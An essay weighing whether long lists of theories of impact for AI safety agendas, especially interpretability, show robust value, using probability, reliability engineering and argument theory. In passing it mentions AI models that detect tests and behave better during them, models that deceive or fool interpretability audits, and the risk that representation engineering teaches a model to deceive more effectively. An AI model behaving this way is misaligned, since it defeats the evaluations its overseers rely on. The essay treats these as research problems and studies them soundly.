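# Long lists of theories of impact: robust value or a search for reasons?

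## What a theory of impact is, and why some agendas have many

In AI safety, a theory of impact is an account of how a piece of research would reduce risk from AI. It runs from the work, through the people who would have to use the results, to the harm this would prevent. The idea comes from the evaluation of social programmes, where it is usually called a "theory of change", a name many AI researchers also use. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students, warns against the common mistake of doing the research and assuming that "impact will magically happen afterward".

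Most theories of impact belong to a research agenda, a programme of related projects with a common aim. The boundaries of an agenda are loose. Arb Research, whose 2025 review of technical AI safety covers about 70 agendas, says that similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may unite one. The review gives a theory of change for most agendas, often in a single sentence. For example, the theory for filtering training data is roughly that a model not trained on dangerous material will not learn dangerous skills from it, and that this protection is harder to remove than one added after training.

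A medical researcher can count recoveries. Alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has no comparable outcome to count, because the catastrophe it is most meant to prevent lies in the future. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) says that the worlds in which the research matters "will have been radically transformed by AI development", yet researchers have to choose concrete work now. If no catastrophe comes, that alone will not show which agenda, if any, prevented it.

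Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers can rarely study their real goal directly, because future models will differ in kind from today's. The company's interpretability team instead uses proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that check progress towards a goal nobody can yet test. In one example, the team wants to be able to judge how well aligned future models are. This is difficult if models recognise a test and behave better during it, so a nearer goal is to stop them doing so. The proxy task is to try to suppress this habit in a current model that has it. Such proxies have improved a good deal since 2022, because current models do show deception and awareness of being tested. But a good score still measures only the current model, and any conclusion about future models depends on the theory of impact.

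Some agendas need only one such theory. According to Arb Research, researchers test whether AI agents can copy themselves onto new computers so that developers notice when a model can do this and act before they lose control of it. Interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, is instead united by an ability that researchers hope to acquire, much like microscopy, and people can put an ability to many uses. This is an innocent explanation for a long list of theories, and it applies to any agenda built around a method or a body of knowledge, but it does not show that the uses are good.

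### Nanda's list of 19

The best-known long list is Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). It collects 19 arguments that Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had heard for why the work matters, as a first step towards thinking about it more clearly. Nanda acknowledged that the categories were not carefully thought out, that some of them overlapped substantially, and that the list could have been much shorter with more effort. In a later review of the post, Nanda estimated having spent one to three hours on it.

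Several of Nanda's entries go back to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a report of conversations with Olah, who then led interpretability work at OpenAI. Olah gave four ways in which interpretability could help. At least six of Nanda's entries come from those four, because Nanda split one into two entries and Hubinger had already derived a further use from another. The total of 19 therefore depends partly on how finely the compiler divides the ideas. Jenny Nitishinskaya's *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), an exercise for researchers that started from Nanda's list, has 11 entries. Nitishinskaya found that single items on existing lists sometimes mixed several distinct ideas, so the shorter list did not come from merging alone.

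Each entry, with one exception, describes a causal path from the research to a benefit. The simplest is auditing. A developer finishes training a model, looks inside it for signs of misalignment, and releases it only if it passes. Nanda also lists a narrower version, in which the developer looks only for deception. This is easier, and may be possible for someone who understands only scattered parts of the model. Nanda included it in case interpretability turns out to be harder than hoped. Another path uses interpretability tools during training, by making what they find part of the score that the model is trained to improve. In the ambitious version, the tools are so good that training cannot produce a model that fools them. In the modest version, training could produce such a model, but it tends to produce honest ones because they are easier to reach.

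Other routes to impact are less directly tied to the finished product. Interpretability might speed up the rest of alignment research, since researchers whose method had failed could look inside the model for the cause instead of guessing from its answers. Developers might also give up building systems that act in the world, and instead train a model on some data, read out what it had learned, and leave the acting to people. Olah called this microscope AI and thought it unlikely to be competitive. Rival developers who could inspect each other's systems might trust each other more and cooperate more easily. Interpretability might also change the field's habits. Olah compares researchers to people who have only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood, and so see nothing to worry about in a bigger one. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when there is no analysis.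 Similarly, if researchers came to expect some understanding of their models, it would become obvious how little they understand.

The exception is the fourteenth entry, "Epistemic learned helplessness", a phrase for declining to act on arguments because one cannot tell the good ones from the bad. Nanda opens it with "Idk man, do we even need a theory of impact?" and then asks in what world understanding black-box systems would not help.

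A theory of impact stated in one line can depend on many conditions. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, examined the auditing route in the comments under the list. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If the audit finds a deadly fault, the developer holds the model back and somebody else builds a similar one. For the audit to matter, people must have been unsure about the danger, the tools must produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the time gained must make a difference. In Shah's view, using the tools in training requires only that training without them would lead to deception and that training with them would not. Shah added that the number of conditions is not all that matters, since each has its own probability. Still, entries on the list can differ greatly in how much they assume, and counting them does not show this.

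### Arguments for a claim and routes to a benefit

Suppose three neighbours each report that it rained in the night. Their reports are evidence about a single fact. Learning that one neighbour was asleep may make us a little less sure that it rained, and another report may make us more sure, but neither changes how much rain fell. Now suppose three pipes feed a cistern. The pipes are separate causes, so blocking one reduces the amount of water, and adding another can increase it until the cistern is full.

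A theory of impact is a route by which research could have an effect, such as reducing risk. People often treat these routes as evidence that the research matters as well, and the wording of Nanda's post makes this easy, since the title refers to theories of impact and the introduction to arguments for why interpretability matters. Interpretability will reduce risk if any one of the routes works, so every route that could work makes that outcome more probable. But a route with almost no chance of working adds almost nothing to the probability, however persuasive it sounds.

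The mistake is to count the length of the list twice, taking nineteen considerations as evidence that the conclusion is right and nineteen benefits as evidence that the value is large. The first inference does not follow, because the routes are not observations of the same fact. Some even interfere with each other, which true observations of one fact cannot do. Nanda doubted that a tool could survive use in training, because training pressure would break it, and a developer who had broken the tool this way could hardly rely on it for the final audit.

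The fourteenth entry rests on a general presumption that understanding is useful, and names no path from understanding to safety. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended that presumption by observing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. If the point is sound, it supports basic research generally, and its support for interpretability doesn't depend on the other 18 entries.

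### Two readings of a long list

On the favourable reading of a list like Nanda's, any one of its routes would be enough to make the research worthwhile. The agenda is then robust, meaning that its value survives when any one of its routes or assumptions fails. This is attractive when researchers do not know what their field's hardest problem will turn out to be. A plan with a single path to success depends on correct guesses about which systems people will build, how those systems will go wrong and who will be in a position to act, while an ability with many uses depends on fewer such guesses. Nanda takes a similar view in a later review, preferring to have "a bunch in mind" over reasoning backwards from one "specific and fragile theory of change". Google DeepMind likewise advises researchers who explore without a fixed target to pick settings that look useful from several perspectives,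 reasoning that such work has a good chance of staying useful as plans shift. It also asks for at least one somewhat plausible story of how the work helps.

The unfavourable reading is that the list came from motivated search, in which people look for reasons to support a conclusion they already hold and keep the ones that fit. This can happen without dishonesty. People come to interpretability because they find it absorbing, are good at it, or have a hunch that it must matter, and they find the reasons afterwards. The forum curator who featured Nanda's post reported a "vague sense" that interpretability should help, but found it surprisingly hard to spell out how. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) began as a critique of the list, has since said that it is "too easy to say" that an agenda will help.

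How the list was made does not settle which reading is right. Nanda gathered arguments already in circulation and thought some were much more important than others, which advocates don't usually do. But the arguments came largely from people who did or admired interpretability research, so even a fair selection from them would be one-sided. Both readings could also be true, since a hunch may be correct and someone who looks for reasons to trust it may find real ones. Still, the two readings lead us to expect different things, and we can check three of these differences.

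If the agenda is robust, its routes should fail separately, so bad news about one should leave the others about as likely as before. Motivated search may not produce such a list, because the easiest way to lengthen a list is to restate an entry that relies on the same assumption. Nanda's post lists auditing a finished model, auditing it for deception and auditing it partway through training as three items, but all of them depend on tools that the model does not fool. This condition is a shared bottleneck, meaning that every route that needs it fails if it is not met. The cultural route needs much less, because even a partial understanding of small models could make ignorance about large ones embarrassing. Nitishinskaya's exercise is a practical way to sort the routes by how much human understanding each requires, how complete the explanation of the model must be, and whether a method that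 never looks inside the model would do as well. Nitishinskaya also suggests that methods that look inside may fail in different circumstances from other safety methods. That would be a reason to fund interpretability alongside other agendas, but it would not show whether interpretability's own routes fail together.

When a route on a disjunctive list fails, the list should get shorter and its supporters somewhat less confident. If they started from the conclusion, we should expect a replacement to appear about as soon as a route fails, and their confidence to stay the same. New routes are not suspicious in themselves. A year after criticising the auditing route, Shah added a benefit that the criticism had left out, which is that rivals may feel less need to race a company they know audits its models deeply. Shah had no failing case to defend.

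Finally, if a useless agenda could have produced the same list, the list's length is no evidence of value, even if every entry is sincere. The standard for a plausible route is not high. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future*, a forum post, urges researchers to work out one concrete path from their work to a good outcome. It constructs such a path for talking to friends and family about extinction risk: the public influences politicians, politicians can agree on international limits, and one's friends are members of the public. The post calls this story entirely sound but doubts that the activity is the best use of anyone's time. Lists have also multiplied. Posts that link to Nanda's include "Another list of theories of impact for interpretability", from April 2022, and similar collections for the science of deep learning and for AI auditing. A useful control would be a list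 for some agenda that its compiler thinks worthless, written with the same one to three hours of effort. If that list also came to 19 entries, we could attribute the number to the compiler's ingenuity and would learn nothing from it about interpretability.

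## Probability theory: how the value of many weak routes adds up

Even if every route on a list is offered sincerely and someone has put a fair probability on each, we still don't know what the list as a whole is worth. The same 19 probabilities could belong to an agenda that will probably do some good or to one that almost certainly won't.

Write p₁ for the chance that the first route succeeds, p₂ for the second, and so on. It is easiest to start with the chance that all of them fail. Route i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the routes are independent, meaning that the fate of some tells us nothing about the fate of the others, we can multiply these failure chances together. What remains is the chance that at least one route succeeds:

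P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If each of the 19 routes on a list as long as Nanda's has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^19, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62%. The 5% is invented, since nobody has measured these chances. Long lists are attractive because the agenda can be more likely than not to achieve something even if a critic is right that every route is improbable.

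If we know nothing about how the routes depend on each other, we can only give limits. The chance of at least one success is never below the chance of the likeliest route, because whenever that route succeeds, at least one has. It is never above the sum of the chances either, because the sum counts an outcome in which three routes succeed three times over. So

max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one success) ≤ min(1, Σ pᵢ)

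In the example, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 5% if all 19 succeed in the same circumstances and 95% if no two succeed together. Some routes may tend to exclude each other. If training against an interpretability tool spoils the tool for auditing, as Nanda suspected it might, those two routes together cover more circumstances than two independent routes would. More often, though, whatever helps one use of interpretability helps the others too, which lowers the chance. A range from 5% to 95% is too wide to guide a decision, so an estimate has to account for dependence between the routes.

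### When every route needs the same thing

Now suppose that all 19 routes need interpretability tools that people can trust, that these tools have a 10% chance of ever working, and that if they work, each route independently has a 50% chance of success. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, so a reader who rates the entries one at a time will notice no difference from the first example. But there is a 90% chance that the tools never work and every route fails. If the tools do work, at least one route is almost certain to succeed. The chance of at least one success is therefore 0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁹), or almost exactly 10%.

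Five routes behind the same bottleneck would already give 9.7%, so the other 14 together add only 0.3 percentage points. The agenda can survive the failure of any single route, but every route fails if the tools do. Its defender could remove the entries one at a time, find each time that the others are unaffected, and never test the assumption that the tools will work.

There is a way to do the sum that is right under any dependence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use it to estimate the chance that humanity survives advanced AI. They describe four ways to survive, any of which would be enough. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals may keep them from destroying us, or people may be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. To combine the four,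 the philosophers suppose at each step that the earlier layers of safety have failed, and ask how likely the next one is to hold. For two routes A and B this gives

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B, given that A failed)

The last factor contains all the information about dependence. In the bottleneck example, the first route has a 5% chance of working. If it fails, that is some evidence that the tools don't work, and the second route's chance drops to 2.6%. After two failures the third has a 1.4% chance, and after three the fourth has 0.7%. Each route adds half as much to the total as the one before it (5 percentage points, then 2.5, then 1.25), so the total approaches 10%. If the routes were independent, the second would still have a 5% chance after the first failed. An advocate who learns that one route has failed and doesn't change the estimates for the others is therefore assuming independence,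 whether or not anyone has argued for it.

Most real lists will be a mixture. The forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that purely "and" and purely "or" models are both simplifications, since a disaster might occur if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. Benefits can have the same form. Suppose that 16 of the 19 routes need trustworthy tools and three can work with partial understanding, perhaps Nanda's two cultural routes and the speeding-up of other alignment research. If every route still has a 5% chance, and the three are independent of the tools and of each other, the chance that at least one route works is 10% for the 16, 14% for the three, and 23% for all 19. The three are worth more than the 16 because they don't all depend on the same requirement.

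Duplicates are a different problem, because if two entries describe the same event, the second adds nothing under any assumption. For example, Nanda noted that two entries in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* overlap a lot. One is to use interpretability to improve human feedback, so that a model learns to do the right things for the right reasons. The next, "informed oversight", is to check that a system is aligned at each step of a training scheme in which models help to train their successors. Nanda kept them apart because the first also applies to systems trained in the ordinary way.

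One entry names no path, and the other 18 fall roughly into five families: checking a model for misalignment, shaping its training, giving outsiders evidence to act on, improving the science and habits of the field, and microscope AI. If each family were really one route with a 5% chance, and the five were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 23%, compared with 62% for the full list. The 23% is somewhat too low, because entries that overlap only in part deserve more than one entry's chance between them. A merged route should therefore often get a higher figure than any of its members, though less than their sum.

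### Benefits that add up and benefits that saturate

So far the question has been whether anything succeeds. A different question is how much good the agenda does on average, and people often slide from one to the other. If route i brings a benefit vᵢ, and the benefits simply add up, then the expected value is

E = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

Correlation does not appear in this formula, so it does not affect the expected number of successes. With 19 routes at 5% each, that number is 0.95 whether the routes are independent or share the bottleneck. Correlation changes only the spread. If the routes are independent, there is a 38% chance that none succeeds, a 38% chance that exactly one does, and about a one-in-four chance that more than one does. If they share the bottleneck, none succeeds in 90% of cases, and an average of nine or ten succeed in the remaining 10%.

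If the value saturates, the ninth success adds very little, and the two cases differ in value. In the extreme, the first success provides all the value, so the agenda's value is proportional to the chance of at least one success, which is 0.62 in one case and 0.10 in the other. An advocate who says correlation doesn't matter and a critic who says it ruins the argument may agree on every probability but have different kinds of benefit in mind.

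Benefits add up when each success does a separate job. Interpretability might help one research team debug its training method and another forecast a sudden jump in ability, and the second gain would add to the first. The knowledge that microscope AI might extract from a model is also additive, since a discovery in medicine doesn't make one in chemistry less valuable. Benefits saturate when several routes lead to a single event. Auditing a model halfway through training and auditing it again at the end may both catch the same deceptive system, which only has to be caught once. Similarly, once evidence has persuaded developers to slow down, more evidence for slowing down adds little. The largest benefit that people claim for these agendas, preventing a single catastrophe, is of this second kind, so the formula for additive value doesn't apply to it.

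In a middle case, each success removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Two successes then remove 36% of the risk, not 40%, so the value saturates slowly. If the routes are independent, the expected share of the risk that remains is 0.99^19, which is a reduction of 17%. With the shared bottleneck, the reduction is 9%. Correlation therefore removes about half the value here, compared with more than four fifths in the extreme case and none in the additive case.

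| Assumption about the routes (each has a 5% chance) | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success | Expected cut in risk if each success removes a fifth of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 independent routes | 0.95 | 62% | 17% |
| 19 routes that all need tools with a 10% chance | 0.95 | 10% | 9% |
| 16 routes that need the tools, three that do not | 0.95 | 23% | 11% |
| Five distinct, independent routes | 0.25 | 23% | 5% |

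The last two rows have the same chance of at least one success, but the second-to-last row has almost four times as many expected successes as the last. Merging duplicates lowers the values in every column because it removes benefits that were counted more than once, whereas correlation doesn't change the first column.

### How other fields handle dependence

Engineers met this problem in safety systems. A plant that must not lose its cooling has a second pump in case the first fails. If each pump fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But a flood, a bad batch of parts or the same maintenance mistake on both pumps can stop them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Safety assessments of nuclear plants have found such failures to be the main reason redundant systems are unavailable.

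The simplest treatment is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components, and that the rest are independent. For n components that each fail with probability q,

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and β = 10%, two pumps fail together about 11 times in 10,000, eleven times as often as under independence. A third pump barely helps, because the first term does not shrink as pumps are added. The 19 routes have the same structure. A list fails when every route on it fails, and the common cause is that trustworthy tools never arrive. The difference is that a route fails much more often than a pump. Each route fails 95% of the time, and the missing tools account for 90 of those 95 percentage points, so β is about 0.95.

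More refined models have separate parameters for causes that disable two components, three, or all of them, and analysts must first decide which components belong in one group. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines such a group as components with a high potential to fail together, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. It also warns that uncertainty about the groups can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. A critic who sees the word "tools" in every entry and concludes that all the routes share a single bottleneck could make the same mistake. A tool that shows why a chatbot miscounts letters may well arrive without one that can defeat a deceptive model. Nuclear engineers can also check their parameters against decades of recorded failures, while anyone who assesses routes to AI safety has to rely on judgement.

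*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to methods for making AI safe. If ten safeguards each independently fail 10% of the time, and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they have the same failure rates but always fail together, the chance is one in ten, which is a billion times higher and the same as with only one safeguard.

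Statisticians approach dependence from another side, by asking how much several correlated estimates of one quantity are worth. Suppose n estimates have equally large errors, with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent estimates it would be σ²/n, so the n estimates carry as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

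independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. With a correlation of 0.25, a thousand estimates are worth less than four independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits and called them "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, likewise showed that some number of dependent experts is worth the same as an equal or smaller number of independent ones.

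The effect can be strong in practice, as recent work on AI judges (language models that grade other models' output) shows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges, and the last four added just 0.2 to that total. Any number of similar judges would be worth at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

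The formula for the effective number strictly applies to several people's ratings of the same route, not to the routes themselves. Using it for routes can also mislead, because the average correlation does not determine the chance that at least one route succeeds. In the bottleneck example, any two routes have a correlation of 0.47, which gives an effective number of 2.0. Two independent routes at 5% each would give just under a 10% chance of at least one success, which is close to the right answer. But if 13 of the 19 entries were exact duplicates and the other six were independent, the average correlation would be nearly the same, at 0.46, and the effective number would be 2.1. There would then be seven separate routes, and the chance of at least one success would be 30%.

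Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found something similar in panels of judges. Their ten main judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, but this number did not predict how accurate the majority vote would be. When mistakes were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable. The majority's reliability depends on which judges make mistakes together, which the average does not show.

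Names are not a safe guide to it either. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, judges built on the same family of models shared more errors than judges from different families, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.34. Together, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and a new prompt added little compared with a new family. But on one of the datasets that Hossain and colleagues used, judges from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than judges from different families, and on another they shared more. The names of entries on a list can mislead in the same way. "Enabling regulation" sounds political and "auditing" sounds technical, but a rule that requires developers to audit their models is worth little if no audit can be trusted.

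### How small errors grow with the length of the list

These sums all assume that each route has a 5% chance of success. If the true chance is 0.5%, the expected number of successes is 0.095 instead of 0.95, so the list looks ten times as valuable as it is. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one success drops from 62% to 9%. The rater is off by only 4.5 percentage points on each route, which hardly seems a serious mistake for a guess about the future of technology. If a rater gives an agenda with one route a 30% chance when the true chance is 25.5%, the same error hardly changes the conclusion.

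The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the reverse of the better-known multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages that must all happen, gives each a slightly too low probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. The standard example is Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate, based on six stages, that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. In the reverse case, someone divides an event into many ways it could happen, gives each a slightly too high probability, and adds them up to a large number. According to the post, people rarely write out this sum. They say that the case is disjunctive and leave the overestimate implicit, which makes it harder to find.

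The post also concedes that the criticism applies only if the separate chances are too high. If a rater's estimates are too low as often as too high, and the errors are unrelated, the errors partly cancel. With a typical error of 4.5 percentage points per route, the sum over 19 routes would typically be wrong by about 20 points, while a consistent bias of the same size would make it wrong by 86. There is reason to expect some upward bias when the true chances are small, because probabilities stop at zero. An estimate for a route with a 0.5% chance can be too low by half a point at most, but it can be too high by 5 or 10 points without seeming implausible. Psychology and the way the list came about may add to this bias.

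Rating the entries on a coarse scale makes the problem worse. Nanda suggested that readers rate each entry out of 10, and a small discussion group that tried it ranked speeding up alignment research first and auditing for deception second. Nanda warned against taking the ratings seriously, though they seem a reasonable way to find out where people disagree. But someone who turned them into probabilities would struggle to distinguish a 1 in 20 chance from a 1 in 200 chance, and the total value of a long list depends almost entirely on that difference.

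### What the research adds, and what it can cost

A route can succeed and still add nothing, because something else would have produced the same benefit. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a castaway on a desert island who can leave on a boat from either of two companies. If both send one, it hardly matters which company gets the credit. To estimate the chance of rescue, one should ask how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not. Similarly, if one success is enough to secure the whole benefit, the counterfactual value of a research agenda is the chance that it succeeds and everything else fails.

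If other methods, such as testing a model's behaviour from outside, have a 40% chance of delivering the benefit anyway, and their success is independent of the agenda's, we multiply the agenda's probability by 0.6. The 62% for independent routes becomes 37%, and the 10% for the shared bottleneck becomes 6%. But independence is as doubtful here as it was within the list. Interpretability may work best on fairly simple and honest models, for which easier methods are enough. If other methods succeed 80% of the time in the cases where the tools work, the 6% falls to 2%. Alternatively, tools that look inside a model may succeed exactly where the model hides its behaviour from every outside test, and then nearly the whole 10% is a real addition. Without knowing the dependence, we can only say that the agenda adds between 0% and 10% in the shared-bottleneck case.

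When benefits are additive, we do the subtraction separately for each route, and it can remove all the value of some routes while leaving others intact. Nobody has another way that obviously works to read out what a model has learned about chemistry and put it in a textbook, but there are many other ways to persuade a regulator.

The sum should include harms as negative values, but lists of theories of impact seldom mention them. Research that produces benefits can also cause harm. Representation engineering, for example, finds the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Dung and Mai worry that this could teach a model to deceive more effectively instead of removing the deception, especially when developers combine it with training. Another harm is false reassurance, when a developer releases a dangerous model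 because a faulty tool found nothing wrong with it.

The bottleneck that limits the benefits does not limit these harms. False reassurance happens when the tools don't work, which in the example is 90% of the time. If one in 20 of those cases leads to a harm as large as the hoped-for benefit, the chance of harm is 4.5%. That would cancel most of the 6% left after subtracting what other methods deliver. The figures are again invented, but they show that harms can't be set aside as unlikely, because a single one can weigh as much as 19 benefits that all depend on the same 10% chance.

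A positive estimate does not by itself justify choosing the agenda, because researchers who work on it are not working on something else. A rival agenda might have only one route, with a 30% chance of delivering the same benefit. If the 19 routes are independent, the agenda with the long list has a 62% chance and is the better choice. If they reduce to five independent routes, its chance falls to 23%, and with the shared bottleneck it falls to 10%, so the rival is better in both cases. An agenda that looks fragile because everything depends on one assumption can therefore be three times as likely to succeed as one that looks robust.

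Researchers can usually pursue both the list and the rival. If the rival already has its researchers and succeeds or fails independently of the tools, adding the list still raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 7 points, because the list can succeed in the 70% of cases where the rival fails. A third agenda with a 20% chance of success would add nothing if it succeeded only when the rival did. Dung and Mai make this argument for safety techniques in general. They think research should often favour a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of the others, even over one that fails less often.

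They also tried to find out which techniques fail together, by checking seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three cheap methods that train a model on feedback shared almost all their weaknesses. Representation engineering, which stands for interpretability in the comparison, was vulnerable to only two conditions: deception that emerges early in training, and dangerous generalisation from training to new situations. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, can in theory expose early deception, so using both techniques would leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered. They based these judgements on reasoning rather than observed failures, and call the exercise exploratory. It lends some support to Nitishinskaya's suggestion that methods which look inside a model fail in different circumstances from other methods.

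### The order of an estimate

The order of the corrections matters because each one changes what must be estimated in the next. Merging duplicates comes first because they inflate every later figure, including the sum, which correlation does not affect. Two entries are duplicates if neither could succeed without the other. Merging them leaves five routes in the example.

The next step is to list the conditions each route needs to work and look for bottlenecks, which are conditions that appear on more than one list. Some will be technical, like trustworthy tools, and others will concern people, like a developer willing to delay a release. Suppose four of the five routes need trustworthy tools and the fifth, better science and habits, does not.

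One should assign probabilities only after that, first to the bottleneck and then to each route on the assumption that the bottleneck is passed. Rating the routes separately and adjusting for correlation later is a mistake, because a 5% estimate alone doesn't show whether the doubt is about the tools or their use. If the tools have a 10% chance of working, each of the four routes that need them has a 50% chance if they do, and the fifth, which doesn't need them, has a 5% chance, then the chance of at least one success is 14%. If the benefit were additive, one would add up the routes' values instead.

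Next, we subtract harms and the benefit that other methods would have delivered anyway. If other methods have an independent 40% chance of delivering the benefit, the 14% falls to about 8%, and a 4.5% chance of an equally large harm reduces it to about 4%. The comparison with rivals has to come last, because the rival needs the same adjustments. Its 30% falls to 18% after we subtract what other methods would have delivered, and any harms of its own would lower it further.

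With these figures, the rival agenda is well ahead. Five more routes behind the same bottleneck would add less than half a point, but raising the chance of trustworthy tools from 10% to 34%, with everything else unchanged, would make the two agendas about equal.

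## The theory of argument: can many weak arguments make a strong case?

Nobody has measured the probabilities used in the arithmetic of routes. Supporters of an agenda usually have a set of arguments, none of which would convince a sceptic alone. In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training and a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a defence of relying on such sets. Sinick had previously looked for one relatively strong argument when approaching hard questions, such as whether donors should pay for work on AI risk, which depended on inputs like what kind of AI people would build by default. Sinick's answers kept changing as new information came in. New information more often confirmed the views of other people, some of whose arguments seemed to Sinick too weak to mention. Sinick came to think that these people were combining many weak, largely independent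 arguments and accepting the conclusion they jointly supported.

Sinick's worked example is the claim that a degree in a quantitative subject, such as engineering or economics, raises a student's expected earnings. He gives six arguments for it and a reply to each.

| Argument for the claim | Counterargument |
|---|---|
| Graduates in these subjects earn more | They may have been abler or better connected from the start |
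| Finance and software pay well and need quantitative skills | School mathematics may be enough, and stricter grading may keep students out of law and medicine |
| The degree signals intelligence to employers | Students can signal it in other ways, and lower grades send a bad signal |
| Quantitative courses give more practice in testing beliefs against the world | Earnings may depend more on social connections, which a heavy workload hinders |
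| Conventional wisdom supports the claim | Conventional wisdom is often wrong, and here it probably rests on the correlation in the first row |
| Clever friends who enjoy attacking conventional wisdom have not attacked this piece of it | They attack only a few of the many views they could |

Sinick reasoned that to dismiss all six arguments, one has to assume that all six counterarguments succeed. If each has an even chance of succeeding and they are independent, the probability that all six succeed is 0.5⁶, or about 1.5%. Sinick added that they are not fully independent, since the point about lower grades appears twice, and settled on about 90% confidence in the claim.

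The 1.5% is easy to misread. It is the chance that no argument survives, so the other 98.5% is the chance that at least one does. This is the same sum as for independent routes, where one success is enough. For evidence, one success is not enough. The degree may really signal intelligence and still lower a student's earnings by lowering the grades. Pieces of evidence combine by multiplying the odds:

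odds afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × … × L₆

Each L is how many times more likely that piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds start even and each L is only 1.5, six pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 11.4, which gives a probability of 92%. That is close to Sinick's figure, although Sinick reached it a different way.

We can multiply like this only if the pieces are independent once we know whether the claim is true. One reader objected that the first two arguments clearly aren't independent, because the well-paid jobs in the second partly explain the high average in the first. According to Sinick's own counterargument, conventional wisdom comes from the same earnings figures, and the silence of clever friends adds little evidence beyond conventional wisdom. That leaves perhaps three separate sources: the earnings figures, the theory about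 signals and the theory about practice. With three Ls of 1.5, the probability is 77%. The case still has some weight, but much less than the number of rows suggests.

### Objections from the discussion

The first objection from readers who replied to Sinick was motivated reasoning. It is easy to think of weak arguments for the side one favours, but wanting a claim to be true does not make it easier to prove. Sinick called this a real weakness, but a smaller one than it seems. Someone using the method lists weak arguments on both sides and weighs them together, and when the stakes are high, also seeks arguments from people who hold the opposite view. Sinick also expected there to be more and better arguments for a true claim than for its negation, and noted that nobody had offered an argument against the claim about degrees beyond the counterarguments already given.

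Another reader doubted this, because whether someone finds a weak argument for a position may depend more on whether they believe the position than on whether it is true. The best answer in the exchange was to reverse the procedure by asking what the world would look like if the claim were true, writing down four to eight independent predictions, and then checking them. This helps because predictions can turn out to be false, while people who look for supporting arguments nearly always find some.

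A second objection was that the arguments people hear depend on who surrounds them. Someone surrounded by supporters of the Blue party will hear dozens of weak arguments for Blue positions and few for Green ones. When the Greens are right about an issue, this person has a better chance of noticing if they ignore the number of arguments and compare the best one from each side. Sinick accepted this as a serious weakness and recommended using both methods together. People who work on interpretability are in the same position, since their colleagues will keep suggesting uses for it. They could compare their best route to impact with the best route of a rival agenda.

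Another objection was that probability theory favours neither style. In the formula for odds, one piece of evidence with an L of 11 has about the same effect as six with an L of 1.5. On this view, Sinick's advice was good for mathematicians and philosophers, who rely too much on single strong arguments, but showing that it was good for everyone would take more evidence. Sinick agreed that each method fails in some settings, but maintained that many weak arguments generally give better predictions about human affairs. The main support for this was the record of GiveWell, which uses both methods and leans towards many weak arguments, but one organisation's record is limited evidence for a general rule.

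A better example is the age of the Earth. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was too young for the slow processes that geologists described. The geologists had only rough indications, but they were nearer the truth, because Kelvin was wrong about how heat moves inside the Earth.

Two further objections apply to long lists in particular. The first is that a list of points for and against hides the structure of a case. Moderate evidence against D hardly matters if a conclusion follows from any one of A, B, C or D, but it badly damages a conclusion that needs all four. A list would show it as one weak point against in both cases. Sinick replied that it is often far from obvious which structure a case has, so someone relying on a single strong argument may get the structure wrong too.

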